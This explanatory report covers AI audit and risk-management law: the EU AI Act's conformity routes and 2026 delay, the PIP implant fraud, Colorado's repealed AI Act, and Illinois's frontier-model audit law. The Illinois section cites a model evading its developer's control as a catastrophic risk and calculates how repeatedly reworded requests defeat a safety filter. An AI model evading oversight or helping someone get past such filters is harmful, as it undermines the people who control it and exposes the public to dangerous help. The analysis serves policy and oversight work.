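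Next, the company estimates the size of the risk. It runs the tool on the records of past borrowers who repaid their loans. The tool would have refused 10 per cent of those with unbroken earnings and 22 per cent of those with a gap. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a bank using the tool for mortgages. On mortgage records, the tool would have refused 30 per cent of the people who repaid.

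The company then has to reduce these risks, by changing the design if possible. It replaces the number of months of continuous earnings with the applicant's income before and after any gap, and it makes the software reject requests for more than €20,000. If a design change can't remove a risk, the company has to control it another way, for example by having a loan officer review refusals in which a gap lowered the score. It must also give banks the information they need and, where appropriate, train their staff.

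Before selling the tool, the company has to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. Suppose it decided that the two groups' rates of wrongful refusal must differ by less than 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. In a new test, the redesigned tool refuses 130 of 1,000 good borrowers with a gap (13 per cent) and 1,000 of 10,000 without one (10 per cent). The difference is 3 points, and its standard error is

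√(0.13 × 0.87 / 1,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 10,000) = 0.011

or 1.1 points. The upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence range is 3 + 1.645 × 1.1, or about 4.8 points, so the tool passes.

The tool passes narrowly, and that result depends on the company's own choices. It would have failed with a limit of 4 points, or with only 500 borrowers in the smaller group, because the upper end of the range would then have been about 5.5 points. Article 9 requires the company to set the limit before the test, because a company that had already seen the results could always choose a limit that its tool met. But the article doesn't specify the limit or require the company to show it to anyone beforehand.

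Finally, the company has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. If 40,000 creditworthy people with an earnings gap apply each year, a 3-percentage-point difference means about 1,200 extra wrongful refusals. The company might call this acceptable because loan officers will correct some of them. Another company could reach the opposite conclusion about an identical tool, because wrongful refusals have no known safe threshold like the bacteria-killing temperature the burger plant could rely on.

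Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If most banks in a country bought this tool, a woman it wrongly refused at one bank would probably be refused at the others too. The provider could argue that this harm comes from the banks' purchasing decisions and is outside its programme.

The Act removes one obstacle that auditors face in New York. A provider may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must protect the data and delete them afterwards. But the provider still has to obtain the data, and many banks don't record their customers' ethnicity.

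### Quality systems, monitoring and the bank's own assessment

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and incident reports, and named people responsible. Small companies can meet some of these requirements in a simplified way. A bank that builds its own scoring tool can count its existing governance under financial law towards most of the duty, but it still needs the AI Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring and incidents.

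Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. The loan-tool company might ask banks every quarter how many borrowers defaulted and how often loan officers overruled a refusal. If the data show a new problem, the company assesses it under the Article 9 programme. But the company depends on the banks for the data, and they cannot report whether the people they refused would have repaid.

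The amendment dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Official Journal text describes the template as voluntary, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This may make it harder for regulators to compare companies.

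Article 27 places a separate duty on some deployers. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring tools or tools that price life and health insurance must assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. A bank would describe how it will use the scores, for how long and on whom, what harm the scores could do, who will oversee the tool, and how customers can complain. It must notify the national authority of the results. Since July, banks have been able to reuse parts of the impact assessment that EU data protection law already requires.

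A private employer doesn't need to do an Article 27 assessment for hiring software, even though the software is high-risk. The assessment covers things the tool's provider can't see. For example, the provider of a loan tool might assume that officers will review refusals carefully, while the bank knows that each officer has four minutes per case.

### Two routes to the CE mark

Article 43 specifies who carries out the conformity assessment. Under internal control, the provider does it alone. The other route involves a notified body, a private organisation that an EU country has approved for the work. *Notification*, an explanation by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes how a country verifies such an organisation and then reports it to the Commission and the other member states.

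| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2–8, including hiring, lending and education | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics without such standards | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

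Internal control has three parts, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces from the Act. The provider verifies that its quality system complies with Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. Nobody outside the company takes part. The procedure also doesn't require the company to keep the people who check a system separate from those who built it, a separation that American banking guidance recommended.

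Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, then periodically checks that the provider is following the system. It can see the training data and carry out its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. If this isn't enough, it can ask for access to the model's internals. As written, these powers are close to the access that Casper and colleagues consider necessary for a rigorous audit.

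According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider may choose any notified body, and it normally pays the one it chooses. The main exception is that a public authority assesses biometric systems meant for police, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions. The July amendment created another exception for some systems under the Commission's direct supervision, such as those built into the largest online platforms. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission picks the notified body, but the provider still pays it directly. As in the Gujarat experiment, the company being assessed doesn't choose its assessor, but the amendment doesn't include the experiment's fixed fee, random assignment or back-checks.

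Many triage tools are medical devices as well as Annex III systems, and the amendment confirms that the medical-device procedure then applies. A notified body would therefore normally assess a tool that ranks emergency patients, while providers of hiring or loan-scoring tools would assess their own.

### Whether the Act is an audit law

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the AI Act requires risk management but no independent audit. These areas include hiring, where New York's much shorter law does require an independent audit. However, New York's law doesn't require a system to be corrected after a bad result. Under the AI Act, a provider that finds its system doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it.

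European authorities can also check a provider's work after the sale. They can demand its documents, inspect its offices without warning and, if necessary, see its source code. The usual maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small companies and, under the amendment, to somewhat larger ones.

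The legislators relied on self-assessment because certifiers had experience with product safety but not with risks such as unfair hiring. An organisation that tests pressure valves may not know how to judge a personality score. Using an outside assessor would also delay the sale of every tool by months and add fees.

The best reason to doubt self-assessment is that German banks understated risk even with models that supervisors had approved. A company that sells loan-scoring software saves money by judging its own tool acceptable, and no supervisor has to approve the tool first. Regulators can still catch false declarations if they have enough staff to examine systems that nobody has complained about.

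Article 43 lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. It could judge how well internal control works by having outsiders recheck a random sample of self-assessed systems.

### The amended timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. The EU adopted the amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

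| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to Annex III systems, 16 months later than planned |
| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies already approved under product laws must have applied for approval under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in Annex I products, a year later than planned |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply, even if they were already on the market |

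The Commission first proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates. The final text makes those the fixed start dates, so companies can plan around them, but the duties could now begin before the standards are finished.

Systems already on the market are exempt for most private customers until their design changes significantly. According to the Official Journal text, the exemption covers a whole type and model. If the loan-tool company sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to other banks for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that might count as a significant change. But software companies update their products often, so many exemptions may be short. The text doesn't explain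 whether retraining a model on new data changes its design.

### Standards and notified bodies

Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into detailed procedures. If a provider follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but without them each provider has to work out what the law requires.

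In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that they missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October 2025, they decided to publish standards without the usual final vote if national members supported the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary, and says that comments on such a draft would have to wait for the next version.

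The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system in Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it has had legal force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The other standards were still in development in October. They include the standard on risk management, which national standards bodies received as a draft in May (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). The loan-tool company can therefore follow a standard for organising its staff and records, but does not yet have one for deciding whether 1,200 wrongful refusals are acceptable.

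It matters who writes the standards because they will influence what counts as acceptable. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

New standards will also reduce the number of outside assessments. At present, a provider of a biometric system would need a notified body, because EN 18286 doesn't cover the requirements for the system itself. Once standards cover those requirements, a provider that follows the standards can do the assessment itself. Makers of some Annex I products will have the same option if their product law allows it.

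There may be too few notified bodies to assess the systems that need them. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI devices (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). After the EU's institutions agreed on the delay in May 2026, Team-NB said that countries might not be able to start approving notified bodies for AI until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for countries to approve the bodies and for the bodies to assess every AI medical device that needs a certificate.

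Team-NB's members would benefit from simpler approval, but recent history supports their concern. The EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017, and so few notified bodies had qualified by 2023 that it gave manufacturers several more years to comply. The July amendment lets notified bodies already approved under product laws assess AI under certain conditions while they apply for approval under the AI Act. They can also use a single application where the product law provides for one. This should ease the shortage, but some of the first assessors of medical AI may have been approved mainly for their knowledge of other devices.

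### Arguments over the delay

According to the amendment's preamble, the delay was justified because the standards were late and EU countries had been slow to set up national authorities. Without standards, companies would have faced higher costs, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the rules differently. For example, the loan-tool company might have redesigned its product to meet a 5-point limit before a later standard set the limit at 3.

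This argument is strong for products that need a notified body. If no approved body exists, a company can't lawfully sell a new device, however safe it is, and patients might lose access to useful tools. Team-NB wanted more time for this reason.

The argument for postponement is weaker for loan-scoring and hiring tools, because their providers need no outside assessor and harmonised standards are optional. Article 9 has been public since July 2024, so a company could have spent two years finding out whether its tool wrongly refuses women after parental leave. Yet these systems received a 16-month postponement, compared with 12 months for products.

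European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, opposed the wider package of amendments as a rollback of protections. People rejected by a faulty system before December 2027 can still use laws on discrimination and data protection, but only if they suspect the fault. The exemption for existing systems effectively lengthens the delay, because any tool launched in the extra 16 months may stay outside the rules until its design changes. A shorter exemption would have answered this objection while still giving companies time to prepare.

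The delay also means there are no results to study yet. Researchers could use the time to record how often current tools wrongly refuse loans or misrank patients, so they can compare those rates with the figures after 2027. For now, the best evidence on notified bodies comes from medical devices.

### What a notified body missed at PIP

An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women in dozens of countries, including some 47,000 in Britain, received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France. For years, PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that it had no approval to use in medical devices.

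EU law required a notified body to assess the implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV approved PIP's quality system and examined the implants' design documents, which described an approved silicone. Between November 1998 and November 2008, it visited the factory eight times, always telling PIP in advance. It never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

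PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the evidence before these visits. The French medical regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. France withdrew the implants that month. A British expert review in 2012 found that they were at least twice as likely to rupture or leak as other implants, but found no evidence of a serious long-term health risk. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

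TÜV Rheinland argued that it too was a victim of the fraud and that the law hadn't required it to test the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the factory's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. For example, a factory that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of silicone, would need 30 tonnes of silicone. If its invoices show purchases of only 10 tonnes of the approved material, an auditor should ask what the other implants contain.

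In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old medical-device law to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to do their job. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June. In 2021, however, an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

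The court's rule has a weakness because a notified body that doesn't look for evidence is unlikely to find any. TÜV's visits could confirm that PIP had procedures for buying and recording silicone, but not that the procedures described what was in the implants. PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy controls had a similar gap.

The EU began changing the rules before the ruling. In 2013, the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years, in addition to yearly audits, and required notified bodies to test device samples. It also set stricter conditions for becoming a notified body.

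These changes address what went wrong at PIP, but if a surprise visit comes at a random time once every five years, a two-year fraud has only a 40 per cent chance of coinciding with it. Manufacturers also still choose and pay their notified bodies. The reform applied to the whole EU at once, so, as in Gujarat after 2015, no comparison group remained under the old rules.

The AI Act adopts only part of the reform. Medical AI remains subject to the medical-device rules, but Annex VII, which governs notified bodies' work on biometric systems, requires periodic audits and does not require any of them to be unannounced. National authorities can inspect without notice, as the French regulator could at PIP, but someone must first give them a reason to do so.

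An AI company could deceive a notified body in much the same way by submitting one version of its model and selling another. The switch would be easier to detect than PIP's use of the wrong silicone. An assessor can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved model's files and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy a customer is running. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single parameter. To catch a company like PIP, the assessor would have to get that copy from the customer.

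## Colorado's risk-management duty, repealed before it took effect

While the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk systems, Colorado repealed similar ones before any company had to comply. In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It would have required companies to run risk-management programmes for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Two years later he signed a replacement, which requires companies to explain such decisions but not to look for faults in the systems behind them. A separate risk-management duty for insurers remains.

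### What the 2024 Act required

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". These were decisions about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. A system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. Unlike New York's law, the Act would therefore have covered an employer that gives equal weight to a software score and a recruiter's rating.

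Developers and deployers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. This duty was narrower than the EU's, which also covers health and safety. For example, software that wrongly rejected a third of good tenants from every group would not have counted as discriminatory.

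A letting company with 80 employees that bought software to score prospective tenants would have needed a programme, with named staff, to find, document and reduce the risk of discrimination. It would have had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the software. Each assessment would have had to describe the software's purpose, data, performance and monitoring, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about that risk. If the company discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

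The software's developer would have had to tell the letting company how it had tested for discrimination, what kinds of data it had used and what limitations it knew of. If the developer learned that its product had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general and its known customers.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. But a deployer's number of employees is a poor guide to how many people its system affects. A letting company with 49 employees might screen 10,000 applicants a year, while a factory with 60 might hire five people.

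### The framework defence

If the attorney general sued under the Act, the court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the Act's specific requirements, though the attorney general could rebut this. A company also had a complete defence if it had found and corrected a violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised risk-management framework. The Act named NIST's framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, and accepted others at least as strict. The company had to prove that it qualified for this defence.

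Suppose the letting company tests its software and finds that it marks down income from disability benefits. Without the defence, the results would be evidence against the company, giving it a reason not to test. The defence would let the company fix the software and defeat a lawsuit over the earlier rejections. This partly addresses the problem Coglianese and Lazer identified, that companies have little reason to look hard for risks that will cost them money. However, the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general would still have discouraged some companies from looking.

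The defence also depended on frameworks that are hard to fail, because NIST's sets few firm criteria and ISO/IEC 42001 covers only management routines. Colorado had tied the defence to the latest version of NIST's framework, and the White House has since told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The federal government could therefore have changed the terms of a state defence against discrimination claims without a vote by Colorado's legislators.

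The law did not require an independent auditor to check any of this. The letting company could write its own impact assessment or pay a contractor to do it. The attorney general could demand the assessment, but the public could not obtain it under the state's open records law. A company's legal position would have depended on documents it wrote about itself, and such documents can be biased in the author's favour, as the German banks' default estimates were.

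The Colorado General Assembly mentioned audits in an exemption for banks. A bank would have counted as compliant if its supervisors' guidance was at least as strict as the Act and required regular audits of the bank's high-risk systems for discrimination. The April 2026 federal guidance on bank models, which supervisors don't enforce, would probably not have qualified.

### Two delays and a repeal

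Polis had signed the 2024 Act with "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* reports that five other leading Colorado Democrats had similar concerns, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have enforced the Act. Weiser called the bill "really problematic" in August 2025, according to a court complaint by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2026).

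The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and at a special session that August they only delayed the start to 30 June 2026. In March 2026, a working group formed by Governor Polis proposed replacing most of the Act with duties to inform people. Legislators introduced a similar bill on 1 May, and the state Senate passed it six days later, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

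The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | Dropped, though older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
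| Developer's information for deployers | Included how it had tested for discrimination | Intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | To the person directly, if possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of a bad outcome | Main reasons and the system's contribution | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
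| Correcting wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable" |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after last use of the system | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

The new law also covers fewer systems. It applies only to software that affects the outcome of a decision, while the repealed law also covered software that was capable of doing so. It no longer covers legal services, and it exempts most health-care organisations except when they make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

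The surviving rights have some force, because the person who reviews a rejection must be trained, look at the underlying evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision and not simply defer to the software. But people have to ask for a review, and each review covers one decision. Suppose the letting company's software wrongly rejects 200 good tenants a year. If a tenth of them ask for a review and the reviewer corrects half of those mistakes, 190 remain wrongly rejected. The programme and the yearly assessment were the parts of the 2024 Act that might have led the company to fix the software for everyone. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to notice discrimination from the explanations they receive, because it shows up only when someone compares groups.

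The new law might encourage testing because, in discrimination suits, it divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did and voids most contract terms that would shift the liability. A developer whose customers used its tool as intended can no longer rely on its contract to make them pay. This incentive only matters if rejected applicants can find enough evidence to sue, and companies no longer have to produce the assessments that might have supplied it.

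### Enforcement and xAI's lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks correction is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has other consumer protection staff, but this is a small addition for a law that covers seven areas of life. The attorney general must report the number of cases and correction periods in January 2028 and January 2029, before the reporting requirement expires at the start of 2030.

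A federal court order may delay enforcement. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the 2024 Act, arguing among other things that it violated free speech and equal protection. It objected that the Act's definition of discrimination exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that a duty to prevent unintended disparities would push companies to adjust their systems by race and sex.

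That argument could apply to any law that requires companies to compare outcomes by race and correct what they find. Its weak point is that companies can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race or sex. For example, the letting company could stop marking down disability benefits for all applicants. The Act also covered only unlawful treatment or impact. The federal government replies that companies would have had to act before any court had found their systems unlawful, and might have removed lawful disparities to be safe.

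No court has ruled on these claims. On 27 April, with Weiser's agreement, a magistrate judge barred him from enforcing the Act, or any replacement passed in the same session, over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the order, listed no such request by 16 November. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) took the deadline for the request to be 11 June, four weeks after Polis signed the new law. But the order can also be read as giving xAI 28 days from the adoption of final rules. Proskauer quotes it that way, and the lack of a filing fits that reading. On that reading, if Weiser adopts the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file. The new law would already be in effect, but Weiser couldn't penalise anyone for breaking it.

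The case may also end without a ruling on xAI's claims. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the new law removes many of the provisions xAI challenged, which could make some or all of its claims moot.

### The arguments over cost

Polis objected that the 2024 Act created a "complex compliance regime", and he and Weiser both warned against a patchwork of different state laws. Polis also supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Weiser opposed. The patchwork argument has some merit, since a company that sells hiring software nationally might have to write a different assessment for each state. But Colorado had reduced this problem by accepting assessments written for other laws if they were reasonably similar to the ones it required.

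EPIC objects that the replacement law removes important safety and testing requirements, exempts many of the industries most likely to use these systems, and doesn't let individuals sue under it. Senator Robert Rodriguez led both the original Act and its replacement in the Senate, so the repeal was not simply a victory for the Act's original opponents. The new law emphasises giving consumers "meaningful and understandable" information, a defensible goal but a different one from preventing discrimination.

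The claim that the 2024 Act would have cost too much is untested, because no company ever had to comply. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, criticises the state for publishing no quantitative analysis of what the rules for the much lighter replacement would cost businesses. The criticism is fair, but without that analysis industry also has no official estimate showing that the costs are excessive.

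Any cost estimate would have to account for how often a company uses its system. A programme costing a hypothetical $50,000 a year would add $5 to each decision at a company that screens 10,000 tenants a year, but $10,000 to each hire at a factory that hires five people a year. An exemption based on the number of decisions would have addressed much of the complaint about cost while keeping the duty for the companies that affect the most people.

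Industry is now asking for more time to comply with the new law. Crenshaw wants at least 12 months after the final rules appear. Weiser's department has kept the January start but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". At the October hearing on the draft rules, business groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

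### What an unused law can teach

The repeal shows that a governor, an attorney general and a large majority of legislators were willing to drop the duty before seeing any results. The long wait before the start date probably made this easier, because companies could already estimate their costs while nobody had yet benefited. The repeal doesn't show that the programmes would have been useless or too expensive. Some companies may have tested their systems in preparation and found faults, but there is no known study of this.

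With the repeal, Colorado also lost a chance to learn from the assessments, which would have given the attorney general records of how companies measured discrimination and what they changed. Outsiders could have rechecked a sample of them.

### The duty that insurers kept

Insurers are a better test because Colorado has required some of them to manage the risks of their algorithms since 2023. Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by using outside consumer data, such as credit records or buying habits, or algorithms that use it. Both AI laws treated insurers subject to this statute as compliant in their insurance business. The 2026 law still applies when insurers use AI to hire staff, and it lets the insurance commissioner write new rules on what they tell customers.

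The statute allows differences between groups that the underlying insurance costs reasonably explain. An insurer breaks it if its data correlate with a characteristic such as race and people with that characteristic fare worse than those costs reasonably explain. If an insurer's model charges one group 12 per cent more but the group's claims justify only 4 per cent, the insurer has to account for the other 8 percentage points. This test is more definite than the "reasonable care" standard in the 2024 Act, although insurers can dispute what the claims justify.

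The state's insurance regulator applied the duty to life insurers in November 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. An insurer must keep an inventory of the outside data and models it uses, make its board and senior managers responsible for them, test for unfair discrimination and supervise its vendors. Life insurers have had to report on their compliance every year since December 2024. As with bank models, the insurer's own staff do most of the checking and a government supervisor reviews their work, without an independent auditor.

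The regulator also proposed a test for life insurers in 2023. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, which New York forbids its auditors to do, and investigate further if approval rates differed by at least five percentage points. Estimating race avoids the gaps in New York's data but introduces errors. For example, if an insurer approves 90 per cent of one group and 83 per cent of another of the same size, and the method assigns 15 per cent of each group to the other, the measured gap would be 7 × (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 4.9 points, just below the threshold for investigation.

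No test results from these insurers are known to be public, and no known study has examined whether the duty changed their prices or approvals. The annual reports can give the regulator evidence of compliance, such as an inventory and a responsible committee. Evidence of outcomes would be easier to get than for most AI laws, because many life insurers sell similar policies in several states. Researchers could compare how approval rates and prices for different groups changed in Colorado and in neighbouring states after 2023. They would have to check whether insurers had changed their models nationwide in response to Colorado's rule, because the comparison would miss any resulting improvement that occurred in all the states.

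## Yearly audits of frontier AI developers

On 6 July 2026, less than two months after Colorado dropped its risk-management duty, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The act imposes a risk-management duty on companies that train the most capable AI models and requires them to undergo a yearly independent audit. California and New York already required these companies to publish safety plans. Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

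### Which developers Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

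Revenue is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A new company that has spent $3 billion on training but earns $100 million a year would be exempt from the audit, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

The Act's safety plans cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot whose bad medical advice injured 60 people in 60 separate conversations would fall outside the definition.

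### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, reduces the risks it finds and decides whether to release a model. It must also cover the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it.

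Each year the company must also hire an independent auditor. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The ban on financial interests clearly stops an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but it is less clear whether it stops the auditor from also earning consulting fees from the developer. The EU's rules for platform audits explicitly address that conflict. Illinois sets no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

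The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", for example to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, but the Act gives them no explicit right to the full one.

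A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Unlike New York City's law on hiring software, SB 315 therefore lets the state act on what an auditor finds. But $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, and only the attorney general can sue.

Some duties start before the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027, when whistleblower protections also begin.

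### Keeping a promise and being safe

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without learning whether its model is safe. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will release a model only if a filter blocks at least 95 per cent of test requests for help making a dangerous pathogen. Staff try 1,000 requests, the filter blocks 970, and the responsible manager approves the release. The auditor checks the records, repeats the count and finds that the company did what it promised.

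But a person who wants this help can keep trying. If each reworded request has an independent 3 per cent chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78

or 78 per cent. The company passes an audit of compliance with its framework and fails any reasonable test of whether the filter keeps a determined person from getting help.

Suppose a rival promises to block 99.9 per cent of requests and blocks 995 out of 1,000. Someone who made fifty attempts would have about a 22 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The rival's filter is much better, but its auditor must report a deviation and the state could fine the company. A developer that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to promise less.

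Publishing the framework makes developers less tempted to set lenient thresholds, since biologists and rival companies can read it and object to a threshold of 95 per cent. But SB 315 gives no official the power to reject a threshold for being too lenient.

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, reads the audit duty more broadly. It expects auditors to evaluate judgements about model safety and to verify that measures against risk work. The Act allows this, because an auditor who assesses internal controls could point out that a filter test ignores repeated attempts. However, the Act requires a conclusion about compliance, and an auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract has little reason to go further. Auditors of the largest online platforms mostly checked paperwork when the EU's law gave them a similar choice.

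There is a good case for auditing compliance first. Nobody has agreed how safe a frontier model must be, or how to measure it, but an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised. Skipping those tests under pressure to release a model is also a serious danger. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that legislators may lock in ineffective policies if they make rules too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Compliance audits would at least produce evidence about what companies do.

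This argument justifies letting developers choose many of the methods, but it does not justify having no minimum requirements. A regulator could require every filter test to include repeated attempts, and revise that rule each year, without deciding exactly how safe a system must be.

### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework much like the one in Illinois, but it doesn't require an audit. In 2026, California instead began to regulate potential auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

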